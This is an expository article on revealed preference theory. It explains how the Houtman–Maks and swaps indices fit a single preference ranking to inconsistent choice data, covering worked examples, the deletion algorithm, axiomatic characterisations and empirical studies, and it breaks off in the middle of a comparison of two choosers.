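# The Houtman–Maks and swaps indices for fitting one preference ranking to inconsistent choices

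## Inconsistent choices and the search for one ranking

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what people want from what they choose. In the standard model, a person has a ranking of the options, knows which are available, and chooses the best one. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) define a rational individual in roughly these terms in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*. If the model holds, an observer who sees enough of a person's choices can work out her ranking, which economists then use to judge whether a policy makes her better or worse off.

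Records of actual choices often fit no ranking. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015), the economists Apesteguia and Ballester reexamined an experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry in which 128 participants each chose a bundle of two goods from each of 11 menus. Seventy participants each made choices that fit a single ranking. The other 58 made inconsistent choices, including 74 percent of the seven-year-olds and 35 percent of the 21-year-olds.

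Minimal-violation methods still assume one ranking behind such records and look for the ranking that needs the fewest corrections to the record. The methods differ in what they count as a correction. The Houtman–Maks index counts the choices an analyst would have to discard, while the swaps index, which Apesteguia and Ballester proposed, counts the better-ranked options the person passed over.

### Data that fit no ranking

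A menu A is the set of options available in one choice. An observation (A, a) is a menu and the option a that the person chose from it. The relative frequency f(A, a) is the share of all observations in which she faced menu A and took a, so these shares add up to 1 over the whole record. It depends on both how often the menu came up and how often she took a from it. If a person makes 120 choices, faces {x, y} in 30 of them and takes x in 20 of those, then f({x, y}, x) is 20/120, or one sixth, even though she took x two thirds of the times she faced that menu. A menu that rarely comes up therefore carries little weight in any measure based on f.

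A ranking P orders all the options from best to worst without ties, and x P y means that x ranks above y. Three options have six possible rankings, and four have 24. Data are rationalizable if a single ranking makes every recorded choice the best option in its menu.

In the classic example, three choices are enough to rule out a single ranking. Suppose a person chooses x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, and z from {x, z}. The first choice requires x above y and the second requires y above z, so any ranking that fits both must put x above z. The third choice requires z above x. Any two of these choices fit a common ranking, but the three together form a cycle.

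Data can also fail the test of rationalizability in a simpler way, when a person faces the same menu twice and chooses differently. In either case, one stray choice is enough to fail. Because the test gives only a yes-or-no result, it cannot distinguish someone who slips once in a thousand choices from someone who picks at random.

### Two questions

Apesteguia and Ballester begin by asking how serious the deviations from the standard model are and how an analyst should read the choices to learn what is good for the person. Economists had mostly worked on these questions separately. A minimal-violation method addresses both with one calculation, which finds the ranking that requires the smallest total of corrections. The total measures the inconsistency, and the ranking serves as the guide to welfare.

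Apesteguia and Ballester also use the index value to judge how much to trust the ranking. A low value makes the ranking more credible. If the value is high, the analyst has reason for caution and might restrict attention to options over which the conflicts are milder, or adopt a specific model of how the person makes mistakes.

A low index value is evidence that a single ranking describes what a person does, but inferring what the person wants from that ranking requires a further assumption. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, give the example of Norman, who prefers oranges to bananas and bananas to apples but consistently mistakes apples for oranges. He therefore always takes apples over bananas. His choices are perfectly consistent, so his inconsistency is zero on any sensible index, but the ranking that fits them wrongly places apples above bananas.

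If a person has one stable preference and her choices contradict each other, at least one of those choices was a mistake. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that the contradiction gives no basis for deciding which. If she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, any one of the three choices could be the mistake. A minimal-violation method treats the choices that disagree with the best-fitting ranking as mistakes, but it can do so only because the analyst has already decided how to count disagreements.

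### The common form

That decision has a definite place in the mathematics. Apesteguia and Ballester write a whole family of indices, which they call general weighted indices, in the form

minimum over P of Σ f(A, a) · w(P, A, a),

where the sum runs over all observations. The weight w(P, A, a) is zero if a is the best option of A under P, and positive otherwise. To compute the index, take a candidate ranking and go through the record. Where the person chose the best available option, add nothing. Where she did not, add a penalty w multiplied by the frequency of the observation. Do the same for every other ranking. The smallest total is the value of the index, and the ranking that produces it is the minimal-violation ranking.

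Suppose each observation in the three-choice circle has frequency 1/3 and each disagreement carries a penalty of 1. The ranking x above y above z disagrees only with the choice of z from {x, z}, so its total is 1/3. The rankings y above z above x and z above x above y also disagree with one choice each. The remaining three rankings disagree with two choices each and total 2/3. The index is therefore 1/3, and three rankings tie for best. If the analyst has reason to think that confusing x with z is a minor error and halves the penalty for it, the total for x above y above z falls to 1/6, and that ranking becomes the only best one even though the observed choices are the same.

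The indices in the family differ only in w, the penalty for a disagreement between the ranking and a choice. Houtman–Maks sets w to 1 for every disagreement, and the swaps index sets it to the number of options in the menu that rank above the chosen one. Varian's index, designed for consumers with budgets, sets w to the smallest share of the budget that would have to be cut to make every option ranked above the actual purchase unaffordable. Apesteguia and Ballester add versions for analysts who know more about the options. In one, the penalty depends on which two options the person confused, so it can reflect prices or other attributes. In another, it depends on the two options' positions in the ranking, so choosing the second over the first can carry a larger penalty than choosing the tenth over the ninth.

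Apesteguia and Ballester prove that an index has the form above exactly when it meets four conditions.

- Continuity: a small change in the data makes only a small change in the index.
- Rationality: the index is zero when the data are rationalizable and only then.
- Concavity: a mixture of two data sets is at least as inconsistent as the weighted average of the two taken separately.
- Piecewise linearity: the possible data sets divide into as many groups as there are rankings, and within each group the index is linear in the frequencies.

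Concavity matters in what follows. Two records can each fit a ranking perfectly and still conflict when pooled, because they fit different rankings. Piecewise linearity ties every data set, however inconsistent, to a particular ranking.

Several older measures fall outside the family. Afriat's index is the smallest proportional cut that removes all the contradictions when applied to every budget at once. It can still be written as a minimum over rankings, but it uses the largest violation where the general form uses a sum, so a severe mistake counts the same whether the person makes it once or every week. Other economists count violations of a consistency condition such as the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which a person breaks when she chooses a from one menu and b from another although both menus contain both options. These counts involve no ranking, so they can answer only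 the first of the two questions. The WARP count also misses the three-choice circle, since no two of its menus have two options in common. The money pump index of Echenique, Lee and Shum measures each circle by the money a trader could extract from someone who chose that way. It is a better guide to severity than a count of violations, but it also yields no ranking.

The four conditions require only that w be positive for a disagreement and zero otherwise. The analyst decides how bad it is to pass over one option for another, rather than inferring it from the data.

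### Frames, and a data set with two of them

Some inconsistency is noise, such as a lapse of attention or an arithmetic error, but some has a pattern. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, call observable information a frame if it affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. A voter may respond to the order of names on the ballot, and an online shopper to the retailer's default option. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. Suppose 40 percent of customers allow it when they have to opt in and 65 percent allow it when they have to opt out. Customers control their data under both policies, but most withhold it under the first and most share it under the second.

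Whether something is a frame depends on what the person cares about. Goldin and Reck note that someone who takes hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer shows no framing effect, because the season changes how much she wants each. The classification is harder in an example from Bernheim and Taubinsky, where Norman orders next week's lunch either at 1 pm, just after eating, or at 4 pm, when he is hungry, and his order may depend on the hour. An analyst can treat the hour as a frame, in which case one of the two orders is presumably a mistake. Or she can suppose that Norman cares about when he orders as well as what he eats, in which case his choices are consistent. If analysts make the second kind of assumption freely enough, almost any behaviour counts as rational. Bernheim and Taubinsky conclude that analysts have to justify what they treat as a frame with evidence other than the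 choices themselves.

The following artificial data set will serve as the running example. One person chooses among three options, x, y and z, always two at a time, and she faces each pair 100 times. In 55 of each 100 choices she sees frame A, and there she acts on the ranking x above y above z. In the other 45 she sees frame B and acts on y above z above x. (The letters A and B here are names of frames and have no connection with the A that stands for a menu.)

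| Menu | Choice in frame A (55 times) | Choice in frame B (45 times) | Pooled count |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x | y | x 55, y 45 |
| {x, z} | x | z | x 55, z 45 |
| {y, z} | y | y | y 100, z 0 |

With 300 observations in all, f({x, y}, x) is 55/300, f({x, y}, y) is 45/300, and f({y, z}, y) is 100/300. Within either frame, the person never contradicts herself. Salant and Rubinstein call this structure a Salient Consideration function, in which each frame brings to mind its own ordering and the person takes the best option under it. The pooled record, however, contains both x and y as choices from {x, y}, so it is not rationalizable. Her 55-to-45 split does not measure how strongly she prefers x to y or z, because it only reflects how often she saw each frame.

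An analyst who has only the last column cannot reconstruct the other two. The same counts would come from a person who always ranks x above y above z, never errs between y and z, and errs 45 times in 100 whenever x is on offer. Salant and Rubinstein prove a general result of this kind for an observer who knows which options a person sometimes takes from each menu but not under which frame. Any pattern such an observer sees could come from some frame-dependent way of choosing. They also show that some of these patterns fit no preference relation, even an incomplete one. For example, a person might take the best available option when in a good mood and the worst when in a bad one. From three options, she sometimes takes the top one and sometimes the bottom one, but never the middle one. A preference relation could explain this only by ranking another option above the middle one. But she sometimes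 takes each option from any pair, so the relation cannot rank any option above another.

### One ranking or several

Ties aside, a minimal-violation method returns a single ranking from the two-frame data. The alternative is set-valued identification, which reports every ranking that the data and the stated assumptions allow, or only the comparisons on which those rankings agree. Suppose that one of the two frames reveals what the person really prefers, but it is not known which. Two rankings then remain, and they agree only that y is above z. The unambiguous choice relation in Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond revealed preference* also ranks only y above z, because it puts one option above another only when the person never chooses the second while the first is available. Economists draw the same contrast between point and partial identification when the unknown is a number. In Goldin and Reck's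 privacy example, suppose that the default pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, and that customers who would choose alike under both policies choose what they prefer. The share of customers who really want to allow the use of their data then lies between 40 and 65 percent, and narrowing that range requires another assumption.

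## The Houtman–Maks index and the choices to discard

The index takes its name from two economists who wanted to know which of a consumer's purchases stand in the way of a consistent account of the rest. Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, start from a record of n periods. In period i the consumer faces prices p_i and buys a bundle of goods q_i. They write q_i R q_j when

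p_i · q_i ≥ p_i · q_j and q_i ≠ q_j,

where p_i · q_j is what bundle q_j would cost at the prices of period i. In words, she could have bought the bundle of period j but bought a different one, which Houtman and Maks take as a sign that she prefers the one she bought. Her purchases satisfy the strong axiom of revealed preference if no chain of such comparisons leads from a bundle back to itself. Afriat had shown that a single utility function can then explain all of them.

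*Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (Dean and Martin, 2011) gives a small example of a violation. A shopper has $10 to spend in each of two periods. When both goods cost $2, she buys one unit of the first good and four of the second. When the first good costs $3 and the second $1, she buys three units of the first and one of the second. Her second bundle would have cost $8 in the first period, and her first bundle would have cost $7 in the second. In each period she could have afforded the bundle she bought in the other, so her two choices imply opposite preferences.

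Koo had already computed, for a panel of American households, the largest number of periods consistent with the strong axiom. He and Hasenkamp concluded that nearly every family made a relatively small number of inconsistent choices. Houtman and Maks also wanted to find every smallest set of periods whose removal makes the remaining data consistent. The shopper above has two such sets, because dropping either period removes the contradiction, and their method finds both.

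### Finding every smallest deletion

Houtman and Maks draw each observation as a node and each comparison as an arrow from the bundle the consumer bought to the one she could have bought. A contradiction is a cycle, a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point. The task is to remove as few nodes as possible, together with their arrows, so that no cycle remains. Designers of logic circuits had already faced this problem, but they needed only one solution.

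The algorithm is a branch-and-bound search, which splits a problem into smaller ones and abandons those that cannot beat the best solution so far. It repeats these steps:

1. Remove any node that has an arrow to itself, and record it as a deletion. Such a node is a cycle on its own, so no solution can keep it. The original data contain none, but step 3 can create them.
2. Drop every node that lies on no cycle, without recording it. Those observations can stay in the data whatever happens to the others.
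3. Pick one of the remaining nodes and try both possibilities. One branch removes it and records the deletion. The other keeps the observation and "absorbs" its node, which means drawing an arrow from every node that pointed to it to every node it pointed to, and then erasing it. The new arrows preserve any cycle that ran through the kept observation.
4. Stop a branch if cycles remain and it has already recorded as many deletions as the best complete solution, since it would need at least one more.

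When a branch runs out of nodes, its recorded deletions form a solution. If that solution is smaller than the earlier ones, the program keeps it and discards them. If it is the same size, the program keeps them all.

The same search works for choices from menus. An arrow runs from one observation to another if the option chosen in the second was available in the first, but the person chose something else there. In the cycle from the previous section, a person chooses x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. The arrows run from the choice of x to the choice of y, then to the choice of z, and back to the choice of x.

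Suppose the search starts with the choice of x from {x, y}. If it discards that choice, the other two lie on no cycle, so one deletion is enough. If it keeps and absorbs the choice, it draws an arrow from the choice of z from {x, z} to the choice of y from {y, z}, and these two choices now form a cycle. Discarding the choice of y gives another solution with one deletion. Absorbing it instead leaves the choice of z with an arrow to itself, so the search has to discard that choice, which gives a third solution of the same size.

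| Choice to discard | Comparisons that remain | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| x from {x, y} | y above z, z above x | y, z, x |
| y from {y, z} | z above x, x above y | z, x, y |
| z from {x, z} | x above y, y above z | x, y, z |

Each option comes first in one of these rankings and last in another. The data determine how many choices to discard, but not which option is best for the person. If an analyst used a program that stops at one solution, the resulting ranking would depend on the program's search order. Houtman and Maks's method shows the tie because it lists every smallest set of choices to discard.

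### The index on finite menus

Later economists mostly used the size of the deletion, not the list of deleted choices. In the general form from the previous section, the index gives every disagreement a penalty of 1, which Apesteguia and Ballester obtain from Varian's index by setting every budget cut to 1. That form minimizes over rankings and the 1985 algorithm minimizes over deletions, but both give the same number. For any ranking, the choices it fails to explain are the ones an analyst would have to discard to keep it. Conversely, if the choices left after a deletion are rationalizable, at least one ranking explains them. The smallest total over rankings is therefore also the smallest share of observations to discard.

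Many papers report the share of observations kept, so a score of 0.9 in those papers is an index of 0.1 as defined here. Dean (2015), in *Testing for Rationality*, uses the number kept and notes that an analyst can divide it by the total.

One more observation can break the three-way tie. Suppose the person also chooses x from {x, y, z}, and each of the four observations has frequency 1/4. The new choice puts x above z, which contradicts the choice of z from {x, z}. It also forms a second three-step cycle with the choices of y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. Every cycle includes the choice of z from {x, z}, so discarding that choice removes them all, and no other single deletion does. The index is therefore 1/4, and the ranking is x above y above z. Every other ranking disagrees with at least two of the four choices.

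This record also shows how the bound shortens the search. Suppose the search starts with the choice of z from {x, z}. Discarding it gives a solution with one deletion. Keeping it means discarding the choice of x from {x, y, z}, but the choice of z still forms a cycle with the choices of x from {x, y} and y from {y, z}. This branch would need a second deletion, so the search stops there. On long records with many overlapping cycles, the number of branches can still grow very fast.

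### What a count of deletions leaves out

Dean and Martin credit the index with two advantages: it applies to any kind of choice data, since it needs no prices, and a few errors do not overwhelm it. Dean illustrates the second by comparing the index with Famulari's measure, which counts the pairs of options on which the comparisons conflict. Suppose a person takes the best of four options, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. Those choices fit one ranking. If she then takes the worst option from the full menu, every pair is in conflict, because chains of comparisons lead both ways between any two options. Famulari's measure therefore reaches its maximum after one bad choice, while the Houtman–Maks index is 1/4 after one and 2/5 after a second.

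The Houtman–Maks index is simple, but it counts every discarded choice equally. Apesteguia and Ballester take a record that fits one ranking perfectly and add a single stray choice from the menu of all options, in which the person takes either the second-best option or the worst. The Houtman–Maks index equals the frequency of the stray choice in both cases, although she gives up far more by taking the worst option. The swaps index is higher in that case.

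When the choices are purchases from budgets, the analyst can measure the size of a contradiction in money. Dean and Martin compare their shopper with a second one who faces the same two budgets. She makes the same purchase in the second period, but in the first period she buys two units of the first good and three of the second. Both shoppers contradict themselves, and removing one period makes either record consistent, so both have an index of 1/2. Yet the second shopper's contradiction is smaller. Her first bundle would have cost $9 in the second period, only $1 less than she spent, whereas the first shopper could have saved at least $2 in either period by buying the bundle she chose in the other.

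A count of deletions also does not show whether the discarded choices are consistent with one another. If a person facing the same menu four times takes a, a, b and b, the smallest deletion removes two choices. It also removes two if she takes a, a, b and c. Two rankings are enough to explain the first record, but explaining the second takes three. Dean draws this contrast between the Houtman–Maks index and the smallest number of rankings that together explain every choice, a measure proposed by Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler. In the two-frame data of the previous section, the ranking with the fewest disagreements is x above y above z, and it requires discarding 90 of the 300 choices. All 90 come from frame B and fit y above z above x, but the index would be the same if they were 90 unrelated slips.

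### Removing a comparison instead of a choice

A choice from a large menu reveals several comparisons. Someone who takes y from {x, y, z} reveals y above x and y above z. If she also takes x from {x, y}, the two choices conflict only over x and y, but under the Houtman–Maks index the analyst must keep or discard the choice from the larger menu as a whole. Discarding it also removes the evidence for y above z, which her other choice does not contradict. As a result, five of the six possible rankings tie, since each disagrees with just one of the two observations. Two of the five put z above y, and one of those puts z first, although she never chose z.

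If the analyst may remove single comparisons, one removal is again enough, and it can be either of the two conflicting comparisons of x and y. But the comparison that puts y above z is now kept in both cases, so only the three rankings that place y above z remain. *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (Dean and Martin, 2016) bases its minimum cost index on removing single comparisons. The index is the lowest cost at which an analyst can break every cycle in a set of purchases.

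In the article's online appendix, Dean and Martin list three changes that turn a program for the Houtman–Maks index into one for the minimum cost index. The new program removes comparisons instead of observations, minimizes their total cost instead of their number, and divides the result by total expenditure. The cost of removing a comparison is the amount the shopper would have saved by taking the other bundle. For the first of the two shoppers above, removing the cheaper comparison in the contradiction costs $2 out of the $20 she spent, so her index is 0.10. For the second shopper, it costs $1 out of $20, so the index is 0.05.

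The index therefore depends on both the number of contradictions and the amount of money they involve. Calculating it requires prices or another outside measure of each comparison's strength. When no such measure is available and removing any comparison in any observation carries the same weight, the total to minimize is the number of better-ranked options passed over, which is what the swaps index counts.

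### When a good score means little

With any index, a low value is informative only if the menus could have produced a high one. If the record consists of two menus with no option in common, no pattern of choices can form a cycle, so everyone gets a perfect score. The three pairs formed from x, y and z are only a slightly better test. There are eight ways to choose from them and only two form a cycle, so a person who tosses a coin for each choice gets a perfect score with probability 3/4.

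Budgets can fail to test consistency in a similar way. If a consumer's budget grows enough each year to include everything she could afford before, she could never have bought a later bundle in an earlier year. All the arrows then run from later years to earlier ones, and no cycle can occur. Houtman and Maks cite several studies of national consumption in Europe and the United States that found hardly any violations. Where incomes rose steadily, such a result is weak evidence that people were consistent.

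A common remedy, which economists trace to Bronars, is to simulate people who choose at random from the same menus and compare their scores with the real ones. Dean and Martin did this for 977 Denver-area households, using two years of their packaged food and drink purchases. On average, removing comparisons worth 0.16 percent of a household's spending made its purchases consistent. Simulated households that chose at random from the same budgets needed only 0.45 percent, so Dean and Martin conclude that the real households were only moderately more rational than random choice. When they pooled the purchases of 30 households and treated them as one person's, they had to remove comparisons worth about 12 percent of spending, compared with 8.12 percent for pools of random households. The pooled budgets evidently could expose cycles, and the contradictions came largely from fitting one preference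 to people who wanted different things.

### Consistency in an experiment and at the supermarket

If the index measured a general ability to choose well, people who scored well in one setting should also score well in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Of the 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in every month of 2019 and 2020, 1,055 also took part in an experiment. In each of its 22 rounds, a participant divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would count. For the supermarket data, Chen and colleagues totalled each customer's purchases by month, which gave 24 observations of the quantities of meat and vegetables she bought and their average prices.

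They computed four measures for every person, the Houtman–Maks index among them, and simulated random choice from the same budgets. Expressed as shares to discard, the averages for the Houtman–Maks index were:

| Setting | Actual choices | Random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, 22 rounds | 11.7% | 30.3% |
| Supermarket, 24 months | 7.5% | 14.0% |

People's actual choices were more consistent at the supermarket than in the experiment. Relative to random choice, however, they did better in the experiment, beating it by almost 19 percentage points, compared with only 6.5 at the supermarket. A separate test, which reshuffled each person's own spending shares across her budgets, also classified more of them as approximately maximizing a utility function in the experiment (77 percent) than at the supermarket (23 percent).

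The scores in the two settings were almost unrelated. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put people in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.05 for the Houtman–Maks index. It was even closer to zero for Afriat's index, the money pump index and the minimum cost index, so the choice of index is unlikely to explain the result. Within each setting, the indices ranked people's consistency in largely similar ways. The rank correlation between the Houtman–Maks index and the minimum cost index was almost 0.8 in both settings.

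In a second experiment, 302 other customers did the same token task, divided money between themselves and another participant, and split a budget between ham and tomatoes. Customers with higher Houtman–Maks scores on one task tended to have higher scores on the others, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.45. At the supermarket, by contrast, scores on Afriat's index for one pair of years had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19 with scores for another pair.

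Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may consist of several skills, so that solving an unfamiliar problem in an experiment draws on different abilities from doing the weekly shopping. A simpler possible explanation is that the supermarket scores are too unstable. A shopper's score in one pair of years hardly predicts their score in another, so it cannot be expected to predict behaviour in an experiment, even if some common ability exists. Chen and colleagues accept that measurement error may contribute, particularly through the way they had to construct the monthly budgets. They also found signs that shoppers' preferences in spring differed from those in autumn and winter, and that preferences differed between discounted and full-price purchases. Someone who wants more vegetables in spring can therefore appear inconsistent over the year, and the index counts the months that do not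 fit as choices to discard.

### Finding an ideal answer in a survey

Because the index only counts choices, researchers can use it where the measures built on budget cuts make little sense. Seror (2026), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, applies it to survey answers. Seror assumes that a respondent has an ideal answer to each question and likes other answers less the further they are from it. To test this, Seror's Priced Survey Methodology repeats the same questions and attaches a price to each answer. The total cost must equal a fixed budget, so a respondent who raises one answer must lower another. In some rounds an answer costs more the further it is from the bottom of the scale, and in others the further it is from the top, so the trade-offs approach the ideal answer from different directions.

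Afriat's index is hard to apply to this design because it shrinks every budget toward a common origin, on the assumption that more is always better. A respondent whose ideal answer is 6 does not gain by moving to 9, and budgets that start from different ends of the scale have no common origin. The Houtman–Maks index finds the largest consistent set of answers, and requires only a rule for deciding whether a set is consistent. Here, a set is consistent if one ideal point and a utility function that meets Seror's conditions can together explain every answer in it.

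Seror used the method in June 2024 with 469 French respondents. They rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that policies should support disadvantaged groups and, separately, groups that contribute to the economy. Each respondent answered once freely and then under 19 different constraints. On average, a single ideal point could explain 82 percent of the constrained rounds, which leaves three or four rounds to discard. None of the simulated respondents who answered at random had a perfect score, so the test is not one that anyone would pass, but this does not show how far 82 percent is above the typical score for random answers. Seror did not pay respondents according to their answers, and acknowledges that low consistency could reflect little effort or confusion about the sliders as well as preferences without a single ideal point.

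For the median respondent, the ideal points that explain the most rounds cover less than 1 percent of the answer space. Ties still occur, as in the three-choice cycle. For 35 percent of respondents, these points lie in two or more separate regions, which explain the same number of rounds but require discarding different ones. Seror therefore reports the whole set of points and warns that their average may explain fewer rounds.

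## The swaps index and the better options passed over

The swaps index grades each mistake by counting the available options that rank above the one the person took. Apesteguia and Ballester define it as

minimum over P of Σ f(A, a) · |{x in A : x P a}|,

where the bars stand for the number of options in menu A that P ranks above the choice a. The count is 0 if she takes the best option, 1 if she takes the second best, and so on down the menu. Each option in the count would have to swap places with a before the ranking could explain the choice, hence the name. A ranking that produces the smallest total is a swaps preference. Since the frequencies add up to 1, the index is the average number of better options she passes over per choice. It can exceed 1, unlike the Houtman–Maks index, which is a share.

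For the person who takes y from {x, y, z} and x from {x, y}, five of the six rankings tie under the Houtman–Maks index, but only three tie under the swaps index. The ranking x above z above y, for example, drops out because it makes y the worst option in the larger menu, so she passes over two better ones. The remaining three all put y above z.

Ties are common in records as short as this one. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that when the frequencies can take any values, the data sets with more than one swaps preference have measure zero, so frequencies drawn at random would practically never produce a tie.

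### A hundred choices on which the indices disagree

Suppose a person makes 100 choices from two menus. She faces {x, y, z} 60 times and takes x 40 times, y 15 times and z 5 times. She faces {y, z} 40 times and takes y 18 times and z 22 times. The totals for the six rankings are:

| Ranking, best to worst | Choices to discard | Better options passed over |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 42 | **47** |
| x, z, y | **38** | 53 |
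| y, x, z | 67 | 72 |
| y, z, x | 67 | 107 |
| z, x, y | 73 | 88 |
| z, y, x | 73 | 113 |

The Houtman–Maks index is 0.38, with x above z above y as the best ranking. The swaps index is 0.47, with x above y above z as the best ranking. Under this second ranking, the 15 choices of y from the larger menu each pass over x, and the 5 choices of z each pass over both x and y, which makes 25 better options passed over. The 22 choices of z from {y, z} each pass over y, which brings the total to 47.

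Both of the leading rankings put x first, so 20 choices from the larger menu are mistakes under either one. The Houtman–Maks index adds 20 to each ranking's total, whatever she took instead of x. Only the 40 choices from {y, z} then separate the two rankings, and the index favors the one with z above y because she chose z 22 times and y 18 times. The swaps index also takes into account what she chose instead of x, which was y three times as often as z. Over both menus, she took y 33 times when z was available and z 27 times when y was available, so the swaps index favors the ranking with y above z.

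Whether those 20 mistakes are evidence of how she ranks y and z depends on why she made them. If she tends to miss the best option narrowly, taking y 15 times is a sign that y is second best. But if y sits next to x on the shelf and she picks it up by accident, the direct choices between y and z are the better guide, and they favour z. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the true preference is a swaps preference under P-monotonicity, which requires her to take the better of any two options at least as often as the worse when both are available. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) uses their theorem in a model where more deliberation lowers the swaps index.

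### Where the count comes from

Apesteguia and Ballester derive the swaps index from seven axioms. Four of them (Continuity, Rationality, Concavity and Piecewise Linearity) give the general weighted form but leave its penalties open. The other three determine the penalties.

Two of the three concern a small disturbance of consistent data, in which a person faces every menu equally often and always chooses the best option under one ranking. The disturbance replaces a small share of her choices from a menu A with choices of some worse option a.

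- Ordinal Consistency: the increase in the index depends only on how she ranks the options in A, and not on how she ranks anything outside it.
- Disjoint Composition: if two menus have only a in common, taking a from the combined menu is exactly as inconsistent as taking it the same number of times from each of the two menus.
- Neutrality: renaming the options leaves the index unchanged, for any data.

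An index satisfies all seven axioms if and only if it is the swaps index multiplied by a positive constant. The proof starts from the penalty w(P, A, a) in the general form. Applying Disjoint Composition repeatedly splits it into pairwise penalties, one for each other option in the menu. Options ranked below a add nothing, since choosing a over them is no mistake. Each option ranked above a adds the penalty for choosing a over it.

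These pair penalties are all equal. By Ordinal Consistency, the penalty for taking y from {x, y} depends only on x ranking above y, so it would be the same if x and y were the top two options in the ranking. Neutrality requires the penalty for the top two options to be the same whatever their names. If K is this common penalty, the penalty for taking a from a menu is K times the number of better options in the menu.

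### One mistake or several

The Houtman–Maks index satisfies every axiom except Disjoint Composition. Suppose that x ranks above y and y above z. If a person chooses z from {x, y, z}, the analyst must discard one choice. If she chooses z from {x, z} and again from {y, z}, the analyst must discard two. The swaps index is 2 in both cases.

To characterize the Houtman–Maks index, Apesteguia and Ballester replace the sum with a maximum and use a stronger form of Ordinal Consistency. Taking a from the combined menu is then as inconsistent as the worse of the two separate mistakes. In the example, the separate mistakes and the combined one each count as 1. The sum and the maximum differ only when both of the smaller menus contain something better than a.

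Apesteguia and Ballester give two reasons for adding up the better options passed over. First, standard welfare analysis rests on comparisons between pairs of options, so they argue that a measure of welfare loss should too. Second, adding lets an analyst reduce the record of choices to a table of pairwise counts. Finding the best ranking then becomes the linear ordering problem, which is familiar in computer science. This reduction is plainly useful, but the first reason is weaker, because one can accept pairwise comparisons without accepting that losses add up across them. For example, a diner who forgets to turn over the menu may miss three better dishes, but she made only one mistake and would have eaten only one of those dishes.

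### Options passed over and value lost

If an economist knew what each option was worth to a person, the natural measure of the person's loss would be the value of the best available option minus the value of the one chosen. The swaps index counts the better options passed over, so it can rank mistakes differently. Suppose x is worth 10, y 9, z 8 and v 1. Choosing z from {x, y, z} passes over two better options and gives a loss of 2, while choosing v from {z, v} passes over one and gives a loss of 7. The swaps index penalizes the first choice twice as much, although its loss is smaller. Near-duplicates also distort the count. If the larger menu included four close copies of x, choosing z would pass over six better options instead of two, though the person would be hardly any worse off.

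Apesteguia and Ballester reply that the swaps index relies only on the choice data, and that analysts who know more can use one of their two weighted versions. Dropping Neutrality from the seven axioms gives the non-neutral swaps index, which has a penalty for each ordered pair of options. Dropping Ordinal Consistency instead gives the positional swaps index, which has a penalty for each pair of places in the ranking.

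In the 100-choice example, non-neutral weights can change which ranking is best. The ranking x above y above z incurs 27 penalties for passing over y in favour of z, while x above z above y incurs 33 for the reverse. If the first penalty is more than 11/9 of the second and the other penalties stay at 1, the best ranking changes to x above z above y. Positional weights cannot reverse the order of these two rankings as long as taking the third-best option over the best is at least as bad as taking the second-best over the best.

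Neither version gives the economist's measure of loss, because both keep Disjoint Composition and so still add up penalties within a menu. If the penalties equal the differences in value, taking z from {x, y, z} incurs penalties of 2 for passing over x and 1 for passing over y, for a total of 3, but the chooser is only 2 worse off than if she had taken x. The general weighted form allows a penalty equal to the loss relative to the best available option, but an analyst who wants it has to give up Disjoint Composition.

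An analyst can also keep the same count but consider only some rankings. Suppose the options are lotteries, and expected utility theory allows a ranking to put x above y only if it also puts z above w. In Apesteguia and Ballester's example, 40 percent of the observations are choices of x from {x, y}, 30 percent are choices of y from {x, y, w}, and 30 percent are choices of w from {z, w}. The best of all rankings is x above y above w above z, with an index of 0.3, but the theory rules it out. The best ranking it allows is y above x above w above z, with an index of 0.4. Lu and Netzer also extend the index to consumer budgets with infinitely many bundles.

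### Coin tosses, cycles and repeated choices

The swaps index fits a strict ranking, so it cannot represent indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, consider a person who likes x and y equally and tosses a fair coin to choose between them. She loses nothing by tossing the coin, but her swaps index is 1/2, the highest value possible with two options. Her Houtman–Maks index is also 1/2, because half of her choices are mistakes under any strict ranking.

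Apesteguia and Ballester extend the index to allow ties, but only where outside information settles some of the comparisons, such as when one bundle contains more of every good than another. Without such information, a ranking that makes all the options equally good would explain any record of choices. The person with the coin has only two options, and neither contains more than the other, so the extension cannot distinguish her from someone who chooses badly half the time.

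Ok and Tserenjigmid's second example compares two people who choose from x, y and z. One chooses with probabilities proportional to 20, 19 and 18, so in any pair she takes the better option slightly more than half the time. The other takes x over y, y over z, and z over x, each with probability 0.7. The second person's most frequent choices form a cycle, yet she has the lower swaps index. On the three pairs alone, if each comes up equally often, her index is 0.43 and the first person's is 0.48. A ranking can match 70% of the second person's choices on two of the pairs, which more than makes up for matching only 30% on the third. No ranking does much better than a coin toss at matching the first person's choices.

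Ok and Tserenjigmid propose a different test. For each menu, it keeps every option whose probability is at least a fraction λ of the most likely option's, then checks whether some preference explains the options that remain. One person is at least as rational as another if she passes at every value of λ where the other does. The coin tosser and the first of the two people above pass at every value. But for people who always make the same choice from the same menu, the test gives only a pass or a fail, and Ok and Tserenjigmid accept that it is useless for comparing them.

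Ribeiro (2023), in *Comparative Rationality*, objects to the way both indices handle exactly that kind of person. In Ribeiro's criterion, one person is at least as rational as another if, for every group of menus in which her choices fit no ranking, the other's choices fit none either. Take two people, here called Ann and Ben:

| Menu | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y, z, w} | w | x |
| {x, y, w} | y | w |
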